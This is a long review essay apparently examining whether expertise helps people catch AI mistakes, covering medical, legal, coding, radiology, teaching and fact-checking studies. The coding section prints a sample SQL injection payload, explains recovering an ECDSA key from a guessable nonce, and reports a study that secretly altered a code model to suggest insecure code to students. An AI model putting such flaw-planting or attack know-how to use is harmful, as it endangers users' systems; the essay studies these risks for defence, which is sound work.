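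One result suggests that physicians used the written explanations differently from laypeople. Without the AI, physicians' confidence barely correlated with whether they were right (0.08). With written explanations, the correlation rose to 0.49, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians thought harder because they were wary of the explanations. The lead author, Xuhai Xu, told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced users it "may become part of the evidence" that convinces them. This is plausible, but the experiment recorded only people's answers, not how they reached them. Written explanations also raised physicians' accuracy by less (17.7 points) than the AI's prediction alone (25.8 points), though the difference was not significant.

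### Physicians and students on the same task

Comparing laypeople with physicians could show little about the effect of expertise because the two groups had different tasks. Xu and colleagues recognised this and also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This comparison is better evidence that expertise protects people from AI errors, because both groups saw the same kinds of pictures and used the same AI.

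The main statistical comparison is less convincing. It uses the share of "deferential" participants, meaning people who gave right answers only when the AI was right. After adjustment for age, experience and other differences, this share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.4).

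The label mistakenly includes people who ignored the AI and were wrong anyway. For example, a physician might never look at the AI's suggestions and have an 11.5% chance of being right about any picture. If the AI is wrong about two of the pictures, she has a 78% chance of being wrong about both. If she is, and she gets any other picture right, she counts as deferential. A layperson who ignored the AI in the mole experiment, with a 70% chance of being right each time, would have only a 9% chance of being wrong about both.

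The label therefore partly measures skill at the task. Physicians who know more dermatology than students will be right more often about the pictures that the AI gets wrong, so they will get the label less often even if they are just as deferential. Giving both groups the same task removes differences in difficulty but does not solve this problem.

The way people were labelled deferential weakens Zewe's report that the most deferential people performed worst without the AI. Readers of both press articles might take this as a warning about vulnerable users. Among laypeople, the deferential group scored 65.8% unaided and the others 72.5%, a gap of less than one picture in twelve. Some gap would appear even if deference had nothing to do with ability, because being right at the outset about a picture that the AI got wrong raised a person's unaided score and also made them less likely to be labelled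 deferential.

In the regression comparing physicians with students, deference did not fall steadily with experience, although Columbia DBMI says that physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". People with 10 to 20 years of medical experience were about 16 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years, but those with five to ten years, or more than 20, did not differ significantly from the one-to-three-year group. Scores on a short test of reflective thinking were more clearly related to deference. The test consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as how long 50 printers take to print 50 pages if ten printers take ten seconds to print ten. Each extra point on the test went with a 4.4-point lower chance of being deferential. Physicians may therefore be protected partly by a general habit of questioning the first answer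 that comes to mind.

Online recruitment also adds a little doubt about the details participants gave about themselves. The regression tables for the physicians include an under-18 age band, so at least one participant must have given a wrong age or profession.

### Judging before or after the AI

In both experiments, half the participants were assigned to judge each picture before seeing the AI's prediction. The others saw the prediction immediately, then reconsidered their answer with the prediction hidden. If knowledge protects people because they compare the AI's answer with their own, forming their own answer first should help.

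Among laypeople, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share who deferred to it by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though the increase was not significant. Among physicians given written explanations, the share rose by 19 points. Columbia DBMI treats this as the weak point in physicians' resilience, and Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

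The recommendation is sensible and easy to follow, but this experiment gives it only modest support. Dividing 153 physicians among eight conditions leaves about 19 in each, so a 19-point rise amounts to three or four people. The label also has the same problem as before. Accuracy at the end of the second round did not differ between the two orders for either laypeople or physicians. Any harm from seeing the AI first when it was wrong was either too small to affect the final score or offset by the benefit of seeing it first when it was right.

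### From a diagnosis to a decision

Patients usually need to know both what condition they have and whether to wait, see a doctor or go to hospital. Lutton (2026) reports a randomised trial in *JAMA Dermatology* in which people looked at photographs of skin problems. Those who used an AI tool named the condition correctly 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those who searched the web and 36.2% for those who used an interface in which panels of dermatologists stood in for the AI. The AI tool also made people more confident about the diagnosis, but it did not improve their understanding of what to do next.

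In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions drawn from a set of ten medical situations. They asked each person which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do. Participants chatted with one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, used any source they liked.

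Given the full descriptions, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively, which was no better than the control group.

Much of this loss happened before laypeople had a good answer to recognise. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of the conversations. Some participants left out important symptoms, and some chatbots misinterpreted the information they were given. In a case meant to suggest gallstones, one participant described severe stomach pain after a takeaway meal but did not say where the pain was, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

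Relevant conditions appeared in about two thirds of the conversations but only about a third of participants' final answers. So the rate fell roughly 30 points between the full description and the chatbot's suggestion, and about another 30 between the suggestion and the participant's answer. Only the second drop can reflect a failure to recognise a good suggestion, and even then, some people may have noticed the right condition but preferred another that the chatbot mentioned.

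A physician would know to mention where the pain is and would be better placed to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. Experiments like Shekar and colleagues', which show people a finished answer, don't measure the advantage in describing symptoms. Newer chatbots may reduce that advantage by asking better questions. The three in this trial date from 2024, and it is unclear how much the advantage has shrunk since then.

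### Legal advice

There is good evidence about which legal advice laypeople prefer, but much less about whether they can tell when it is wrong. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 288 laypeople, who read legal advice written by lawyers or by a language model. When participants did not know the source, they were significantly more willing to act on the language model's advice than the lawyers', and a second experiment found the same result.

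In the third experiment, participants tried to tell which advice came from which source and did slightly better than chance, scoring about 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People in the medical experiment could not tell the sources apart. The comparison is loose because the models and texts were different, but it shows that a preference for AI advice need not come from mistaking it for a professional's.

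The experiments did not compare participants' willingness to act on correct and incorrect advice, so they do not show whether participants preferred worse advice. Preferring the language model's advice was harmless if it was as sound as the lawyers' and dangerous if it was wrong in places, but the results would look the same in both cases. Because the results include no hit rate or false-alarm rate, they do not show whether participants could detect errors.

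An experiment that gave laypeople and lawyers the same advice with and without planted errors could fill this gap. The results would depend heavily on the kind of error. If the advice gave the wrong deadline for an appeal, a layperson who thought to check could probably find the right one on a court's website. But she could confirm that a cited case existed and still not realize that the advice misread an exception in the judgment. The experiment would need to test the lawyers as carefully as the laypeople, because some lawyers have filed documents with citations an AI invented.

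## Insecure code written with AI assistants

Programming comes closer than law to providing this kind of evidence, because researchers can inspect a program and check whether it contains a flaw. Security flaws are among the hardest to notice. Most bugs show up in use, when a program crashes or gives a wrong total, but an insecure program does what its user wants until an attacker does something no ordinary user would do. Insecure code passes ordinary tests because they check that normal inputs give the right outputs.

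### Two flaws that tests miss

In the study by Perry and colleagues, the participant who submitted insecure code after it passed his tests had asked for a function to sign messages with a method called ECDSA. A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key. To sign, the program picks a new secret number k, computes a number r from it, and then computes

s = (h + r × d) / k,

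where d is the secret key and h is a number derived from the message. (All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime.) The signature consists of r and s, which anyone can see, and anyone can work out h from the message. An attacker who guesses k can therefore rearrange the equation and obtain the key:

d = (s × k − h) / r.

With the key, the attacker can sign anything in the owner's name. The most common mistake on this task among people using the AI was an unsafe source of randomness, which can make k guessable. A signature made with a guessable k is still valid, so a test that signs a message and verifies the signature will pass. A cryptographer would check that k comes from a random number generator designed for cryptography, or from a standard method that derives it from the message and the key. A programmer who doesn't know that k matters may see no problem, because the code calls a signing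 library and the signature works.

Another task asked for a function that adds a student's name and age to a database. The AI often built the command by joining pieces of text, roughly like this:

```
"INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")"
```

This works for a student called Maria. But suppose someone types `Maria', 20); DELETE FROM STUDENTS; --` as the name. The quotation mark after "Maria" ends the name early, and a database that accepts several commands at once will then run the DELETE command and erase every student record. This attack is called SQL injection. A reader who knows about it will notice the plus signs, because they insert user input into a command. She would use a prepared statement instead, in which the program sends the command with blanks and supplies the values separately, so the database never treats them as instructions.

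The injection flaw is easier to find by accident than the signing flaw. A tester who happened to enter the name O'Brien would get an error, because the code would treat the apostrophe as the end of the name. The weak signature would cause no such error. But Perry and colleagues note that the AI often chose libraries described as insecure in their own documentation. A person who knew no cryptography could have read that warning and had a reason to doubt the signature. This is another exception to the claim that laypeople have no useful indirect signs, although it helps only people who think to check the documentation.

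### The first results, from 2023

Perry and colleagues gave 47 people up to two hours for a set of short tasks, five of which counted. About two thirds were undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students or professional programmers. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, and the other 14 worked without AI. Everyone could search the web. The model is too old for the results to indicate how secure AI-written code is now, but they are still useful as a record of how people treated code they could not fully judge.

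| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

People with AI did worse on four of the five tasks, but the group without AI had only 14 people, so each one counts for about seven percentage points. On the signing task, one of the 33 people with AI gave a secure answer, compared with three of the 14 without. Perry and colleagues also report that 12 people with AI (36%) wrote database code that was open to injection, compared with one person without (7%). They found both differences statistically significant (p = 0.039 and p = 0.041) using a chi-squared test, which is unreliable for such small counts. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value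 of about 0.07 for each.

The 7% figure also conflicts with the paper's breakdown of answers, in which 21% of the group without AI, or three people, wrote injectable code. If the breakdown is right, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

In the signing task, most people used unsafe randomness, at about the same rate without AI (9 of 14) as with it (20 of 33), though the AI may have made the mistake easier to commit. Secure answers were rarer in the AI group largely because more of its answers did not run or could not be graded.

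In a regression that pooled all five tasks, having AI roughly halved the odds of a secure answer (p = 0.056), as did never having taken a security class (p = 0.049). The p-values fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, but the two estimates are almost identical. Either effect could plausibly be anywhere from a cut of about 70% in the odds to practically nothing. Pooling several answers from each person also makes the sample look larger than it is, unless the model accounts for some people being more careful than others. The study gives good reason to suspect that AI access did harm and that security training helped, but it is too small to show how much.

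### Confidence and copying

On every task, people with AI rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, the average rating was 3.5 with AI and 2.0 without. This suggests that the AI gave people false confidence, although the 2.0 average is based on at most six people.

AI users who wrote secure code also trusted the AI less than those who wrote insecure code. On the task about opening files, average trust ratings were 1.5 for those who wrote secure code and 4.0 for those who didn't. On the signing task they were 1.0 and 3.53, but the 1.0 is one person's rating, because only one AI user signed securely. Distrust may have made people check more carefully, or knowing more about security may have made people both trust the AI less and write more secure code. One participant, who described being very weak at JavaScript,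 said "I trusted the machine to know more than I did".

Copying rates give some evidence of how security knowledge affects people's use of AI output. On the encryption task, people with security experience copied 9.2% of the AI's outputs into their code, compared with 22.4% for people without it. On the database task, the rates were 6.7% and 25.3%. Experience made no visible difference on the signing task, where the rates were 16.7% and 15.0%. Perhaps general security training makes people wary of injection but seldom covers the random numbers used in a signature.

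Perry and colleagues did not report separate copying rates for secure and insecure outputs, though, so lower rates may reflect only a greater readiness to reject AI code in general.

### Studies that found little harm

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other early experiments with more reassuring results. In *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023), 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C. Those who used an OpenAI model produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those who did not. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2024), 25 students and professionals worked on two problems, also in C. People who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote more secure code for the harder problem, but Copilot had no effect on security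 for the easier one.

These results conflict less with Perry and colleagues' findings than they seem to, because C was the only language in which their AI users did no worse than people without AI. Programmers often make security mistakes in C on their own, so there may have been less room for an AI to do harm. Twenty-five people are also too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

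*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with a newer assistant. The researchers hired 159 freelance developers and assigned 53 each to the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. All of them wrote the registration, login and link-management functions of a small website and were told to pay attention to security. The researchers gave each of the 138 working programs one point for each of five flaws it avoided. The average score out of 5 was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini.

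| Flaw | Programs with the flaw, no AI | Programs with the flaw, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 19% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 11% |
| Cross-site scripting (a visitor's text can run as code) | 79% | 76% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another site can trigger actions by a logged-in user) | 96% | 95% |

Injection was more common with AI in 2023, but in this experiment it was about half as common with AI as without it. That drop could be due to chance, but the drop in insecure password storage probably wasn't. Gemini seems to have helped with well-known flaws and made almost no difference to those that nearly everyone missed. Only four participants said they had done anything about request forgery.

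The overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but the effect of programming experience was. Each additional standard deviation of experience (about five years) multiplied the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.43 according to the paper's text, but by 1.23 according to its results table. Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot fully substitute for experience.

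Their figures do not show this. Paid Gemini multiplied the odds by 1.54 compared with no AI, so its estimated benefit is at least as large as that of five more years of programming. The estimate is less certain (p = 0.065 after correction for comparing three groups), but that is not evidence that the benefit is small. Experience had a modest effect in any case. The correlation between years of experience and security score was 0.2, so experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores.

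Developers who reported prior security experience scored no better than the rest, averaging 1.95 points against 2.20, a difference that was not significant. The paper gives the odds ratio as 0.75 in one place (p = 0.058) and 0.77 in another (p = 0.151). Without AI the two groups scored almost the same, but with paid Gemini the developers who reported no security experience did better, at 2.68 against 2.00. Jost and colleagues suggest that people with security experience may have been overconfident. A rough calculation from the published averages shows that chance could easily explain why the gap appeared only with Gemini. The study also counted a single course or some spare-time work as security experience.

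### Writing secure code and catching the AI's flaws

Nearly all of these figures measure how secure the finished code was, not how well people caught the AI's mistakes. A developer whose AI wrote secure code from the start scores the same as one who found and fixed a flaw. The benefit of experience in Jost and colleagues' study also comes from an analysis that included people who worked without AI. They did not test whether experience mattered more in the groups with Gemini, which they would have needed to do to show that it helps people catch AI errors.

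A few participants did describe checking Gemini's work. One noticed that its first answers stored passwords as plain text, and credited background knowledge of password storage for catching this. Another changed a database query Gemini had written and later discovered that Gemini's version had been right. A score for the finished code would not record this false override if the developer later corrected it. A third trusted Gemini's code because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure.

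Park, Park and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring detection in *Aware but Unprepared*, because they planted the flaws themselves. They altered a code-writing model to suggest insecure code on two tasks, and gave it to 61 undergraduates in a security class without telling them about the change. On the first task, the model suggested encrypting data in ECB mode, which reveals patterns because identical blocks of data become identical encrypted blocks. On the second, it suggested a setting that can let an attacker run commands on the computer.

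On the encryption task, 58 of the 61 students submitted code with the flaw, although 51 had completed security coursework. Two of the other three had named a secure mode in their requests, so they prevented the flaw rather than catching it. Only the third caught it, replacing the AI's insecure suggestion. The same student was the only one to remove the dangerous setting on the second task.

All three students who avoided the first flaw had said beforehand that they distrusted the security of AI-written code. Park and colleagues see distrust as a useful first step. But 28 of the 31 students who had expressed distrust, about half the class, still submitted code with the flaw. Even if distrust made no difference, there would be about a one in eight chance that all three students who avoided the flaw came from this group.

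The tasks did not mention security, so this experiment tested whether students would think of it unprompted. Many of them might have recognised ECB mode as insecure if asked. The model also suggested insecure code on both tasks and never offered a secure version for comparison, so the results cannot show how well students distinguished the two.

### When someone mentions security

An experiment on password storage helps separate a lack of knowledge from a lack of attention. A website should store a password only after putting it through a slow, one-way calculation called a hash, so that someone who steals the database cannot easily recover the password. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) hired 80 freelance developers to write a registration page. They told half to store passwords securely and, separately, told half to use an AI tool.

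Of the 40 developers who received no security instruction, 32 handed in code that left passwords unprotected, compared with 9 of the 40 who received one. The researchers then asked these 41 developers to make their passwords secure, and 35 sent in a new version. Among developers with neither instruction, the average score rose from 1.3 to 5.2 out of 7. Most of these people evidently knew how to protect a password or could find out, with or without an AI's help, but had not thought to do it.

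Some of the six who declined to revise their code were sure that their passwords were already "encrypted", when the code had only rewritten them in Base64, a format that anyone can convert back. Reminding these developers about security did no good, because they thought they had dealt with it. The same researchers also watched 21 computer science students do the task. Eleven stressed the importance of checking AI answers, but only two students checked every piece of AI code before using it.

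Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, gave freelancers a similar task and an imitation of ChatGPT set up to recommend MD5, an old hash so fast that a thief can try enormous numbers of guesses. The experiment split 76 developers into four groups and tested security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions and official guidelines on password storage. All three improved security awareness. Yet 32% of the developers warned that the AI's recommendations were insecure still accepted weak code, mistakenly and often confidently believing that it was safe.

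The warning gave these developers a reason to be suspicious, but they didn't recognise that MD5 was the problem. To do that, they needed to know about hashes or look MD5 up. This is some of the best evidence in programming that subject knowledge matters for catching an AI's flaw. It also shows that many people can manage without much subject knowledge once they are warned, since about two thirds of those with a warning did not accept the weak code.

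Telling developers that security matters helps much less when the flaw is something missing from the code. Mousavi and colleagues told 44 professional developers that their code would be assessed for security. Each developer completed two Java programming tasks, one with Copilot and one without. The tasks were to open a secure connection to a server and to connect to a user's Google account. None of the programs was fully secure. In the server task, nobody's code checked that the certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker could pose as the server.

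After each task, the developers said whether they agreed that they had solved it securely. They disagreed in only 3 of the 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of the 44 without it, which was not a significant difference. The standard was strict, and some developers may have meant only that their code was reasonably safe. But readers can notice a missing check only if they know, or find out, that it should be there, because its absence leaves nothing suspicious on the screen.

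### Watching professionals at work

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None mentioned security in their first prompt, even though they had just discussed it. (One passage in the paper gives the number as 12 of 14.) Only two of the 14 caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out.

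One of the two developers had about a year and a half of professional experience. The task was to let users update their profiles. The AI's code took the user's identity from the request instead of the login session, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The developer saw immediately that a check was missing. Five others attempted the same task, three of them with four or five years' experience, and none caught an unstated flaw.

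Bappy and colleagues conclude that experience did not reliably predict who would catch security problems, and that specific knowledge and habits of checking mattered more. The case shows that a junior developer can catch a flaw when more senior ones catch none, but it is weak evidence about experience in general. Nobody in the study had more than five years of experience, and with only two successes, even a large effect of experience could have gone unnoticed. Each developer also prompted the AI separately, so the others may not have received code with the same flaw.

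The other successful developer, who had three years' experience, fixed a file-upload bug and then asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The AI pointed out that an attacker could flood the server with requests, a risk the developer admitted they hadn't thought of. Finding a flaw this way takes the habit of asking but no knowledge of the particular flaw.

How much the habit helps depends on which flaws the AI can recognise. Asking for secure code at the outset has given mixed results. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts* reviews earlier tests, including one across five models and four programming languages in which such prompts changed the kinds of flaws but did not significantly reduce their number.

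*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) also cites a test in which a general reminder about security helped reasoning models but not other models.

Mousavi and colleagues went back to 38 of their developers' conversations with Copilot and asked it to review the code and improve its security. At the time, Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a model that is now outdated. It corrected 13 of 14 programs that allowed outdated connection standards, and added the missing check of the server's name in 42% of cases. Every Google account program lacked three protections, which Copilot neither added nor mentioned.

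## The case that experts miss the errors too

The professional developers who missed security flaws could write working code, but some may have known little about security. Stronger evidence that experts miss errors would come from cases where people who clearly know the subject accept a wrong answer. Such cases exist among radiologists, teachers, doctoral researchers, dermatologists and lawyers, though the reasons differ.

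### Trained operators and radiologists

Psychologists studied this problem long before chatbots, in people who worked with automated equipment. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on two related failures. In complacency, an operator with several jobs to do stops watching the one that the machine is handling. Automation bias leads operators to miss problems because the machine did not flag them (omission) or to follow its wrong recommendations (commission). Experts and untrained people showed both failures. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey gave attention a central role in explaining both.

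Experts can show the bias and still show it less strongly than other people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how much experience helps. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

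| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Sensitivity (d′), at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 0.8 |

The last column follows from the other two because radiologists who gave a correct rating despite a wrong suggestion, or a wrong rating despite a correct one, must have rejected the suggestion. The d′ values are minimums because some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong rating.

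When the AI was right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that used a good AI and tracked only overall accuracy might see little benefit from experience. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that expertise helps but is not enough. The size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a real tool.

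Experts may miss some AI errors because they don't look closely enough to use their expertise. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. The median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer, and they looked at those cases less often and for less time.

Experience sometimes protects people much better than it did in the mammogram experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes reported an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers called the scans on which the AI raised false alarms unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and only 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in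 both conditions. Each group made only 30 such ratings per condition, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers, but they were clearly harder to sway than the inexperienced ones.

### When the error is already marked

A radiologist who accepts a wrong rating from an AI may have missed the error, or she may have seen it and trusted the AI over herself. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) describe an experiment in which seeing the error took almost no skill. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers, who averaged about 20 years' experience, a pupil's work on a five-part exercise in their own subject. They also gave the teachers a list of which of the five answers were right. The work already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which some teachers thought came from a colleague and others thought came from an AI.

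The mark of 5 was always wrong. It was too harsh in one version of the exercise, where the pupil got four answers right and deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where the pupil got only one right and deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the table shows how far off these were on average. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| Wrong mark | Colleague's label | AI's label |
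|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Goulas and colleagues report that the remaining error for harsh marks was 22% (0.30 points) larger under the AI label, based on a regression that adjusts for teachers' characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one for harsh marks (95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41). A separate test that pooled harsh and lenient marks did find that the label's effect differed significantly between them.

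The label had a small effect compared with the error that teachers left uncorrected, whoever they thought had made it. Even when they thought a colleague had given the mark, their final marks were 1.4 points from the right one in the harsh case and 1.9 in the lenient case. Some of this may have been deliberate. In their comments, teachers mentioned taking illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account, and a teacher who gives 4 for work worth 2 may be encouraging a weak pupil. But kindness does not explain why so many left a harsh mark too low. More likely, they anchored on the 5, meaning that they started from it and adjusted too little.

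The study tests whether experts are willing to correct a mark, and Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that they designed it to isolate reluctance to override. Despite the paper's title, it is not evidence that experts fail to see AI errors, because the list had almost identified the errors for them. Nobody reviewed a correct mark, so the results give no false-alarm rate. The stakes were also low, since the reward for finishing the survey was a €0.50 donation to charity.

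The effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with teaching experience. It looked larger among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the estimates for some of these groups overlapped too much to be sure of a difference. Goulas and colleagues favour the explanation that teachers took the AI's harshness as a sign of competence. They estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions of the exercise, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

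### Specialists checking claims in their own field

The specialists in *DeepFact* had to find the errors themselves. They were doctoral students who had each published at least one first-author paper in the area they were checking. They wrote research questions about that area, AI systems answered with long reports, and the specialists judged whether the scientific literature supported particular sentences in those reports. About a quarter of these sentences were hidden tests. The researchers made most of the tests by introducing an error into a sentence from a report, such as an invented reference, a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

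Specialists working without AI help judged 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly, despite reporting high confidence. This score is hard to interpret because 120 of the 143 tests contained an error, so a person with no skill could have scored 84% by rejecting every sentence. The paper does not report separately how many errors the specialists caught, but its totals set limits. They made 87 correct judgments, and at most 23 of those can have been about sentences without errors. The specialists therefore caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 errors, or 53% to 73%.

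The result also depends on very few specialists. Each checked three of the 15 reports in the test set, which implies there were five. One careless or unusually careful specialist could have moved the average by several points.

Lack of knowledge probably wasn't the main reason the specialists missed errors. When the researchers later showed them how each hidden test had been made, they agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts. Agreeing with an explanation is easier than finding the flaw, but this level of agreement suggests that the specialists could recognise most of the errors once someone had located them. Finding the evidence was the hard part. A single difficult claim could take hours to check, and one report could contain hundreds. In a pilot, the researchers also noticed that people's attention faded as they worked through a report.

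The specialists did much better when they could examine an AI system's verdicts and reasons. After one round, they judged 80.4% of the tests correctly, which was better than both their own first attempt and the AI's score of about 73%. Two more rounds with stronger systems brought them to 90.9%, although by then they had also seen the same sentences several times.

When the AI wrongly disagreed with them, the specialists usually kept their verdict. They did so on 19 of the 23 tests that a specialist had judged correctly in the first round and the AI had not. But the specialist and the AI had both misjudged another 16 tests, and all 16 verdicts stayed wrong. The procedure had specialists recheck a sentence only when the AI disagreed with them, so they were unlikely to recheck an error that both had accepted.

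### Twelve raters and one biology mistake

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured false alarms. The researchers asked 12 university-educated people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. The raters first scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and use of examples. Then they saw an AI's scores and reasons and recorded how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and they kept 26 of these planted errors for the analysis.

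The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They had real skill at telling right scores from wrong ones (d′ of about 1.1), but they missed more than half of the errors. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off. Some of the misses may be differences of opinion, since the raters agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores, and a single researcher had decided the correct scores.

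Raters seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI's. They did so 21% of the time when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of the time when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without revising their ratings. This differs from a nurse seeing a wrong dose and doing nothing, because the raters had scored the videos before they saw the AI's scores. A rater who spotted a planted error may therefore have been right to keep her own score. The low rate of revision is more of a problem when the AI was right and the rater was wrong.

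The planted errors reveal little about subject knowledge, because Dong and colleagues left out any that a rater could not have spotted from the video alone. A real mistake in a video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, is more informative. The narrator said that DNA is copied in the first stage of the division, but cells copy it before the division starts. The AI pointed this out. All 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The raters were experts in teaching, but on this point at least they were no better able than laypeople to spot the mistake.

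This case also shows when extra reviewers don't help. If 12 people each had an independent 44% chance of catching an error, at least one of them would catch it more than 99.9% of the time. Adding reviewers works well against lapses of attention, because people's minds wander at different moments, but it doesn't help with an error that none of them knows enough to see. Reviewers who work together also may not be independent. In the *DeepFact* pilot, a second checker from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, so the two agreed more without being right more often.

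### Giving up a right answer

Experts can also know the right answer but abandon it after seeing an AI's wrong one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on 16 multiple-choice questions each (736 answers in total). After answering each question, the physician saw the answer chosen by CORA, an AI system that looks up medical texts and cites them. The physician judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

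Overall, CORA raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They would have done slightly better by copying CORA, which the published counts imply was right 87.5% of the time.

In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these and abandoned it in 17, which is the false reliance in the paper's title. These physicians had all committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, unlike some in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but that did not fully protect them from its errors. Whether they kept their answer depended heavily on what they thought of the citations.

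| | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA wrong: physician kept a right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| CORA right: physician did not adopt its answer | 33 of 50 (66%) | 28 of 121 (23%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.0 | about 0.3 |

Physicians who thought a citation supported CORA were much more willing to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. They may also have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the difference in d′ could be due to chance because there were so few cases. Written explanations similarly made the laypeople who sorted moles more deferential in general.

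This deference was usually sensible. CORA was right on 93% of the questions for which most of the physicians found a supporting citation, and on 66% of the others. But a passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes a wrong answer look verifiable. These physicians read the source but failed to recognize that it didn't prove the answer.

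The comparison has an important weakness, because the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician already half persuaded by CORA's answer might have judged the passage more generously. Some questions may also have had an unusually tempting wrong option, which would make a passage look supportive and a physician more likely to switch. Either would make citations seem more harmful than they are. The researchers also told the physicians not to consult anything else, whereas physicians in a clinic could open another guideline.

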